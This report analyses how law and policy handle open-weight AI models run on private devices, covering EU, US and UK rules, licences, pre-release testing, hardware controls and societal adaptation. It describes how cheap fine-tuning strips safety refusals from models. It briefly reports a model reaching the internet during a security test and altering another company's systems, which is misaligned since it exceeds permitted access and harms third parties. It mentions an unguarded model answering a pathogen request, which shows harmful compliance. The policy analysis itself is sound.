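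Local models are a weak defence against that extreme kind of concentration. Power over others depends on relative strength, and a model on a gaming card is roughly a year behind the best public ones. Leading companies and governments also have far more computers to run their models on. Howard's vision of a public that can protect itself requires "the full power of AI", which home devices don't provide. Local models are a much better defence against everyday control, such as a provider reading private files, refusing harmless questions or discontinuing a product. To protect against these, a model only has to be good enough for the user's task.

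A dangerous task may require only a fixed level of ability. If home models stay a year behind the most advanced ones, they will not become much more useful as a counterweight to the largest companies and states, but they may eventually become able to help someone make a pathogen. The case for a gatekeeper therefore grows stronger over time for that kind of knowledge, even if it stays weak for most other kinds.

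A gatekeeper with authority over a few dangerous abilities would also have less power to abuse than one that decides who may have capable models. If it could only keep detailed knowledge of pathogens out of published weights, it could do little to affect a start-up's prices, a novelist's plot or a political opponent's access to AI. The limits on its authority would have to hold under pressure, though. The June directive gave no details of the security concern behind it, and it led Anthropic to withdraw two whole models from everyone.

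## What does the law require when a model runs on a private device?

Most legal duties fall on the developer before it publishes a model. People who alter a model or host a copy have far fewer duties, and someone who runs it at home has almost none beyond obeying criminal law.

Suppose a company publishes a language model with 32 billion parameters. A hobbyist removes its refusals and uploads the altered copy to a download site. A third person runs that copy offline on a gaming PC and uses it to break into a clinic's computers. The clinic has to delay treatment, and a patient suffers lasting injury. The break-in is a crime in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, whether or not the intruder used AI. The table shows what other duties the company, the hobbyist and the intruder had.

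| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A copyright policy and a summary of training data; much more for the largest models | No federal safety duty; state reporting duties for the largest models | No general AI law |
| Hobbyist who alters the model | None in this case; a ban covers some tools for sexual images | No AI-specific duty in this case | None in this case; offences cover some tools for sexual images |
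| Download site | Remove illegal content once it knows of it | Few duties over other people's files | Remove child abuse image generators once it knows of them, when the offence is in force |
| Person at home | Exempt from the AI Act's duties for users; criminal law applies | Criminal law applies | Criminal law applies; possessing some models will be an offence |

### What the developer owes under the EU AI Act

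The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that supply models in the EU. The European Commission generally counts a language model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is open source, the developer can skip the documentation and the information for other companies, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights*. The developer still has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Neither the policy nor the summary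 would have made it harder for the hobbyist to remove the refusals or for the intruder to attack the clinic.

To qualify for the lighter duties, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence requires this of companies that earn a lot by selling access to the model, so Moonshot AI probably doesn't qualify.

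Developers also lose the exemption if their model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to show that its model does not have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of what it can do or how many people use it.

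A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. The code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

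### Why a home-sized model falls below the threshold

A common formula gives a good estimate of the computing used to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose the company in the example trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, about as many as Alibaba reported for its Qwen 3 models:

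6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴

This is about 70% of the EU's threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model has systemic risk. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 46 billion parameters to reach the threshold. Epoch AI calculated that the top gaming card could hold at most 40 billion.

The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. If those added another 45%, the model in the example would cross the threshold. Developers don't always publish these figures, so outsiders can't be sure whether a model is above it.

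For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, less than half as many as in the example. The threshold therefore works fairly well for separating giant models from those that fit on a gaming card. It is a much poorer guide to what a model can do, because of distillation and better training.

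### When the person who alters a model becomes responsible

Under the Act, someone who changes a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of a new one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the test as a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators assess this case by case, but they generally presume such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that people who fine-tune models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark.

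For the model in the example, a third is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a home PC sustaining 100 trillion operations a second about 730 years. The hobbyist could fine-tune the whole model on 300 million tokens, the amount of training that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, with about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 40,000 times fewer. Removing refusals usually takes far less than that.

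When someone can't find out or estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. That is still almost 600 times the computing that fine-tuning on 300 million tokens would take.

The hobbyist therefore has no duties under these rules, although removing the refusals made the model more dangerous. A company that spent months improving the same model's Hungarian could become a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, its duties would then cover only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the company would have all the duties of a provider of such a model. The one-third rule spares ordinary fine-tuning the paperwork, but it is based on how much computing power a change uses rather than how dangerous the change is.

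If the hobbyist also combined the weights with a chat program, the result would be an AI "system" under the Act. Article 2(12) (reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX) exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or are subject to the Act's transparency rules. A general chat program might have to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but the Act wouldn't require the hobbyist to restore the refusals.

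### The EU's ban on "nudification" tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, and it covers video and audio as well as still images.

The provider of a system breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make this material. The provider also breaks it if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and images. They must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them.

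These rules treat hosted services and open releases somewhat differently. A provider that still controls its system may have to follow up reports of misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. The regulation mentions open-source release as an example. This seems to be because a developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. The developer must still build in adequate safeguards before release.

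The hardest question for open-weight models is what counts as a significant technical modification. The Oxford study of deepfake models found that a home user can quickly fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person. If that counts as significant, the developer of the original generator is probably not responsible for it. If it doesn't, the developer may have to prevent it, and researchers have found no reliable way to do that once someone has the weights.

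A generator made for sexual deepfakes has a clearly banned purpose, but the ban may not cover everyone who publishes one. The Act's market rules apply to people who supply AI in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing, so a hobbyist who shares a file with strangers may fall outside them. A weights file alone also may not count as an "AI system" until someone adds software to run it. Courts or regulators will have to decide whether the ban covers these cases.

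### The download site and the person at home

The EU's AI Act places no special duties on a site that merely hosts a general-purpose model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can be liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't act promptly. But no EU law makes a language model illegal because it lacks refusals. The site in the example therefore had no duty to remove the copy, though it could have done so under its own rules.

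The Act treats private users differently from businesses. Article 2(10) exempts people from the Act's duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" (text in the legal archive AGORA). The Act's definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, has a similar exclusion (text on SpringLex). A person who asks a local model about an illness or writes a novel with it doesn't have to keep records, assess risks or register anything.

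This exemption also limits the nudification ban, which prohibits use only when a deployer sets out to make the banned material. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake at home for private purposes therefore appears to fall outside the AI Act, though a court might refuse to treat a crime as a purely personal activity. National criminal law may still punish the person, and all EU countries have laws against child sexual abuse material. In practice, the exemption leaves police and prosecutors, rather than AI regulators, to deal with private users.

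### What American law covers

No federal law in the United States sets general safety duties for companies that publish model weights. The White House's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy describes the review as voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention.

MacCarthy uses Meta's Muse Spark to show how odd the exclusion can be. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could then avoid a review meant for closed models even if it had the same fault.

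People who defend the exclusion argue that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. He also describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, so the test is evidence only that the model no longer refused such requests. A government reviewer could test whether a model can help make a virus by removing its safeguards first and having experts check the answers.

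California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new model of that size when they release it, and the law has no exemption for open weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

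New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it requires reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law would have applied to the company in the example, since its model used only about 7% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Even if the model had exceeded that threshold, an injury to one patient would fall far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

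An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down. Supporters of open-weight models objected that nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and lawmakers limited the requirement to models and copies the developer controls.

SB 1047 would still have required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models did not cause critical harm. The duty covered copies fine-tuned by others, unless the fine-tuning reached a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have had to plan for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year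 later, relies mainly on transparency and also applies only to very large models.

Download sites have few duties in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post, though it is unclear how fully that protection covers model weights. The Take It Down Act requires many platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request from the person depicted, but it doesn't require them to remove the models that make those images.

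### What Anthropic's disclosure means for these thresholds

New evidence suggests that 10²⁶ operations is too high a threshold to cover even some of the best closed models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute.

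If SB 53 counts operations the same way, California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model did not cover most of these Claude models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company could choose not to. The disclosure shows that a company can release a leading model without reaching the law's main threshold. However, a large developer that has trained even one model above that threshold still needs a plan for catastrophic risks.

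A lower threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would eventually cover many harmless models too. The EU can partly avoid this problem because the Commission can designate a model on grounds other than computing. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

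The problem is greater for models small enough to run at home. A developer could train a dangerous model that fits on a gaming graphics card without coming near California's threshold.

### The UK offence that reaches private devices

The United Kingdom regulates one kind of model more directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, a service or information in electronic form, so it can include a weights file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act extends the offence to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

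The offence covers a model that someone keeps on a private computer, even if they have never used it. Making or possessing abuse images was already illegal, but possessing such a model was not. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who fine-tune ordinary image generators on abuse images or on pictures of a specific child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found a web page linking to models that depicted 128 named victims.

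The offence is narrow and affects almost no users of local models. A general image generator is not "made or adapted" for abuse images just because somebody could misuse it, and according to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Someone who didn't know what a file was, and had no reason to suspect, has a defence. So does someone who received the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting site is not guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.

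The offence in Section 72 does not seem to be in force yet. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the law firm DWF reported that only some of its provisions had started by the end of June. The government decides when most of the Act's sections start, and Section 72 is not among those that start automatically. The official legislation site still marked *Child sexual abuse image-generators* as "prospective" in late August. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported that several other offences in the Act had started, but did not mention this one. Until it starts, prosecutors must rely on older offences involving the images themselves.

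Finding these models will be difficult. The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child sexual abuse images. Their software takes about 15 seconds to look for copies of images the police already know. It does not detect new images, and an image generator contains none of the known files.

The UK treats tools for making intimate images of adults differently. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists making, adapting and supplying "nudification" tools as an offence, but not possessing them, so someone who only has such a tool at home does not commit this offence. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent can still be a crime. In October 2026, the Home Office published police guidance on the subject, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

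Criminalising possession of a general language model without refusals would be much harder to justify than criminalising possession of a child abuse image generator. The generator has almost no legitimate use outside police work and safety testing, while people use language models without refusals for fiction, research and legal work. In the United States, courts would also have to decide whether the Constitution protects possession of such a model at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, though it later allowed states to ban possession of child abuse images.

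### What a licence can do

Developers can also set conditions through a licence. Licences for open-weight models vary much more than traditional open-source licences do, according to Cooley. Some limit commercial use or the number of users, require companies to display the model's name, or forbid using its output to train a competing model. Many also prohibit harmful uses.

A licence that bans harmful use would give the company in the example a possible claim against the hobbyist and the intruder, but the company would first have to find them. Özcan and colleagues consider licence terms hard to enforce, and point out that Meta's licence prohibited the reported Chinese military use of its models. A developer can end someone's legal right to use a model, but that person's copy will keep working. If the company used a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, removing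 the refusals might not break the licence.

Licences have much more effect on businesses, which have contracts and assets to protect. Cooley advises companies to check that a licence allows their planned uses, including any later fine-tuning or resale. It also warns that a company running an open-weight model itself may lack the protection that some hosted services offer against legal claims. If the model copies someone's protected work or gives a customer harmful advice, the company may have to bear the whole cost. A company that runs a model locally for privacy therefore also takes on the work of securing it, monitoring its use and checking its output.

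### Who pays for the harm

The patient could sue the intruder, who broke in deliberately. But the patient may never learn who the intruder was, and may recover very little even if the claim succeeds. If a court awarded 2 million euros and the intruder had only 20,000, the patient would get 1% of the award.

A claim against the developer would be harder but might be worth more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects hobbyists, but it is less clear whether it protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

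The developer could argue that its model was safe at release and that the hobbyist created the defect later. The patient could reply that a model was never safe enough if anyone could remove its refusals in an afternoon. The directive does not settle the question. A business that removed the refusals and sold the altered model would be in a weaker position, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially can be liable as its manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act's test for general-purpose models, this rule doesn't depend on whether the modification used a third of the original model's training compute.

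In the United States, the patient would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The rules vary by state, but courts often hesitate to hold a company responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit, unless the company could have foreseen it. With thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals, but an attack on a particular clinic is much harder to predict. British negligence law raises similar problems. Developers usually disclaim responsibility in their licences, but those disclaimers would not bind the patient, who never agreed to them.

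The EU considered a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against the hobbyist therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary negligence rules. A claim against the download site would usually fail if the site had no reason to know that the file was illegal or dangerous. If the clinic failed to protect its computers properly, the patient's most practical claim may be against the clinic, because it is easy to identify and probably insured.

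## What could governments do instead of banning open-weight models?

Governments can test models before release, build controls into chips, better protect likely targets of attack, and regulate how people use AI. Testing affects only models that developers haven't published yet, and chip controls wouldn't cover most home computers. Stronger defences help no matter which model an attacker uses, but some take years to build. Laws on harmful use also apply to people who run models locally, though governments can usually enforce them only after the harm has happened.

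### Testing before release

A government can base the terms of a model's release on what the model can do. Testers measure dangerous abilities, such as building a cyberattack or helping a novice make a virus, and compare the results with thresholds the government set in advance. Developers can release the weights of a model that falls below every threshold. Some opponents of a general ban, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, support this approach.

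*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues) describes several options for a model that crosses a threshold. If the model has clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. A stricter option is a sandbox, where researchers experiment with the model but never receive the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the model private.

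Restricting who can download a model has a poor record, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. A sandbox gives users no file to leak, but somebody has to pay for the servers, vet the users and monitor them. Researchers also lose the privacy and permanence of a local copy.

Toh and Jain would have a regulating body decide who may use each model. Their proposal, MAIAM, has three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Weights | Users |
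|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Open | Anyone, anonymously |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Open or restricted, depending on ability | Registered users for the stronger models |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most demanding and consequential work | Not available for download | Vetted organisations, with full records of use |

The body would rate each model on four things: its capability, its autonomy, how much damage it could do in its field, and its declared purpose together with evidence of its safety. The model then goes into the highest tier that any of the ratings indicates:

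tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, field tier, purpose and safety tier)

A developer therefore couldn't get a strong hacking model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

The autonomy rating is hard to apply to open-weight models. It runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. But the user chooses whether the same model answers single questions in a chat window or works for days inside an agent program. A cautious regulator would have to rate the most autonomous use it could foresee, which would put many models small enough to run at home in a higher tier.

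Experts may also disagree about where to put the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both reports concluded that making such a weapon still took substantial expertise. The National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Regulators might set very different rules depending on which report they relied on.

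Testing limits users' freedom only slightly if most models pass, but much more for people who need a model that fails. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would concentrate the strongest models in fewer hands. They also expect some weights to leak and some foreign developers to publish anyway.

### Testing for what users will do later

Because users can alter a released model, Toh and Jain would test whether its safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. A model that failed the test would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence.

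Almost every capable model would fail that test today, since outside testers keep defeating safeguards that developers add after pretraining. It makes more sense to assume that someone will remove a model's refusals. Testers can remove them first, connect the model to a search engine and agent software, and measure how much it helps with a dangerous task.

New abilities are harder to anticipate. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 50% on the hacking test ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 would have passed with a score of 24.4%, but Z.ai then trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. To allow for a 30-point gain, the regulator would have had to lower the limit to 20%, which would have blocked GLM-5.2.

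Such a wide margin may be excessive, because few people who modify models have Z.ai's money and skill. But a regulator has to consider what a well-funded company or government could do with the weights, as well as what a hobbyist could do. The more modification the regulator assumes, the more harmless models it will hold back.

A developer whose model fails could remove the dangerous subject from the training data and train the model again. This is expensive but leaves the model's other uses intact. But a regulator that finds it set a threshold too high can correct the mistake only for later releases.

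### Controls built into chips

The owner of a computer can change any safety software on it, so some researchers want to build the rules into the hardware. Their basic technique is attestation. The manufacturer places a secret key in a protected part of the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a record of, for example, the software it is running or the number of operations it has performed. An inspector can check the signature to confirm that the record came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered it.

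Gomes favours a design called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which adds a separate processor to enforce rules and seals it in a tamper-proof enclosure. The owner of a data centre could then prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. Gomes proposes starting with three rules:

- chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size;
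- the most capable models run only on approved machines, so that nobody can copy them without permission;
- chips check in regularly with an oversight body, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a deadline.

A machine without an internet connection could use a licence stored on the chip, which the owner would renew from time to time.

Gomes presents hardware controls as a way to keep open weights while supervising their use. But tying a model to approved machines would end open release for the strongest models. Recording training runs would preserve open release, but it would cover only large runs, so it would miss most of what people do at home, which is run finished models or fine-tune them slightly.

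Gomes also suggests limiting how much computing a chip can do without attestation, to make it harder to remove a model's refusals. The limit would have to be extremely low. In an experiment he cites, fine-tuning on ten examples, for under $0.20, compromised the safety training of a model hosted by OpenAI. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent practically all other fine-tuning, including by hospitals and hobbyists.

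*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controls to prevent the smuggling of AI chips. It suggests that a chip could estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. This could help keep large numbers of data-centre chips from a terrorist group or a hostile state, but it would not stop someone from running a model on a graphics card they bought legally at a local shop.

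Even if every new graphics card had controls, people would still have old cards without them at home. Gomes compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over many years while old equipment stayed in use. But old cards, unlike old refrigerators, would become more dangerous with age because they could run newer, more capable models. An RTX 5090 bought in 2026 will be able to run whatever 32-billion-parameter models developers publish in 2028.

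### What happened to NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already tried to stop people from using gaming cards for a particular purpose. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Ethereum was then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. On 25 February, NVIDIA began selling the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. The company said a secure check between the card's chip, firmware and driver would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

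The first version of the limiter lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March, NVIDIA accidentally published a test driver that turned the limiter off on some computers. In May, NVIDIA introduced a stronger version on several cards. By August, the mining program NBMiner had recovered about 70% of these cards' full mining speed, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it.

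The stronger limiter therefore worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. That may have been worthwhile, because NVIDIA needed to discourage miners for only about a year and a half, until Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A chip control on AI could similarly be useful even if it worked only for a while.

Mining was a much easier target, however, because Ethereum miners repeated one distinctive calculation that the card could detect. A language model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is writing an email or a computer virus, so a limiter might be able to slow down all large language models, but it couldn't single out the harmful requests. And once one programmer had found a way around the mining limiter, every miner could download the solution.

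NVIDIA's limiter also worked without reporting what the owner was doing. Controls that require a chip to report its activity or renew a licence are far more intrusive. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use them to shut down research, businesses or political activity they dislike, and that surveillance systems tend to be used for new purposes over time. Other countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

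To prevent abuse, Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, just as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to authorise their use. He would also keep public records that nobody can secretly alter, give civil-society groups a formal role in oversight, and make the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. These safeguards could work for a few thousand data centres, but on millions of home computers, even well-run controls would give an outside body a say in what people do in private.

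Sokhansanj prefers controls that the user can change or turn off. He calls them "ethical runtime environments", software that runs around a model and enforces limits the user has chosen. A therapist could use it to block answers that might hurt a vulnerable patient, and the software could check that nobody had swapped the model for a malicious copy. Such software protects people who want protection without restricting anyone's freedom, but an attacker would leave it off.

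### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees that AI could soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she doesn't think governments should try to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Toner's main reason is that the fixed level of ability an attack requires keeps getting cheaper to reach, even as the frontier gets more expensive. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

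Toner argues that governments should instead use the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads, to prepare. They can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying wide release somewhat, which she supports. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI estimates for home models applies to that ability, the buffer has now run out. It may not apply, because general test scores are a poor guide to practical help in a laboratory, but the estimate suggests that a government may have only months to prepare.

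*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organise the preparation. It distinguishes measures that change which models exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm those models do. The second kind can make an attack harder to attempt (avoidance), limit its first effects (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy). The table applies this framework to the two dangers that worry people most, with examples from several of these authors.

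| Stage | Cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early and cooperate across borders to prosecute them | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials |
| Defence | Use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do | Detect outbreaks early and distribute stockpiled protective equipment |
| Remedy | Keep backup power and practise repairs | Produce vaccines and treatments quickly |

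DNA screening is one measure that works against misuse of local models. The supplier checks each synthetic DNA order for dangerous sequences and refuses suspicious orders. Someone with an unrestricted model at home may get excellent instructions from it, but still needs the DNA. The supplier doesn't have to know whether the customer used a model. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening works best if every supplier does it.

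Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it worked. They warn that the last step can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should try such measures before "extraordinary" ones. In their view, three features make an intervention more extraordinary: acting on expected rather than proven harm, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal democratic process. Such an intervention can still be right, but it needs a stronger justification.

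A law requiring tests before release would have the first two features but not the third, because elected lawmakers would have approved it. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 arguably had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan think serious nonproliferation would lead to more such measures, because governments would have to control open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

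The essay cites cybersecurity as evidence that resilience works. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, far faster than any person could. Anyone could download fuzzers, including criminals, but they became a standard tool for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. The essay concedes that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers once knocked major websites offline. It also warns that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

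Stronger defences restrict ordinary AI users very little, though honest biologists face checks on what they buy. The main drawback is that these defences take public money and effort. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this is why governments have neglected resilience. It takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local organisations, whereas the president can act single-handedly against a few AI companies. Restricting those companies can also feel fairer, since they created the risk.

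### When defences take years

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that in biology and critical infrastructure the attacker has a lasting advantage. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. The operator of a power station may be unable to install a security fix because the equipment has to run without interruption, or because the software's maker has closed. Such systems can stay vulnerable for years or decades. An attack could also destroy electrical transformers, some of which take years to replace.

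They conclude that a technology should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. They want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They also want AI companies to protect their weights from terrorists and from their own staff, and governments to keep track of advanced chips.

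An agreement on virology would need to define its limit carefully. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some leading models without biological safeguards beat experts on many virology tests. Open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up, so some published models might already exceed a limit based on those tests. A limit based on practical help in a laboratory would be more relevant, but slower and more expensive to measure.

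The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but gives governments time to build resilience. Toner supports a limited delay, and has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really mean holding back new abilities for a year or two. The two sides still disagree about how long a restriction should last, how intrusive it may become, and whether defenders will be ready when it ends.

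The answer should depend on how long the relevant defence takes to put in place. A hospital can test its backups within months, and a government can buy protective equipment fairly quickly. Both fit within a short buffer, but replacing the control software of a national power grid or developing a vaccine against every type of flu does not. The case for holding back weights is much stronger for dangers that need such slow defences, because even a modest delay could shorten the time in which attackers have the advantage. The case is weaker for a frequently updated web browser, which Hendrycks and colleagues agree can be more resilient.

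Toner admits that preparation may fail. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already on private computers much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. A restriction on new releases would fail in that case too. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if restriction is the main defence, the damage will be greater when it fails. A government that delays a release should therefore fund defences during the delay, and give the restriction an end date so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent solution.

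### Rules on use and shared oversight

A government can also leave models unrestricted and punish people who use them to commit crimes. Criminal law already applies to people who run models locally, and it doesn't burden those who obey it. But the police must find the offender, and a terrorist who expects to die may not fear prison.

Sokhansanj proposes encouraging careful behaviour with safe harbours, which protect people from being sued if they have taken certain precautions. A developer might have to document what a model can do, look for foreseeable dangers and make the model harder to jailbreak. A business or private user might have to follow the developer's safety instructions. They would then not be liable for harm they couldn't reasonably have anticipated. Sokhansanj hopes this would also make people more willing to discuss problems openly, since the fear of lawsuits gives them a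 reason to hide their work.

Ohio has a similar rule for cybersecurity. An organisation that uses reasonable security measures and responds properly to an incident can avoid liability for a data breach. Critics say such laws give powerful companies blanket immunity without doing much for consumers. A bill introduced in California in early 2025 would have protected AI developers that submitted to oversight by a private body approved by the state's attorney general. Sokhansanj notes that the bill left important questions open, including who would sit on the body's board and how to keep large technology companies from dominating it.

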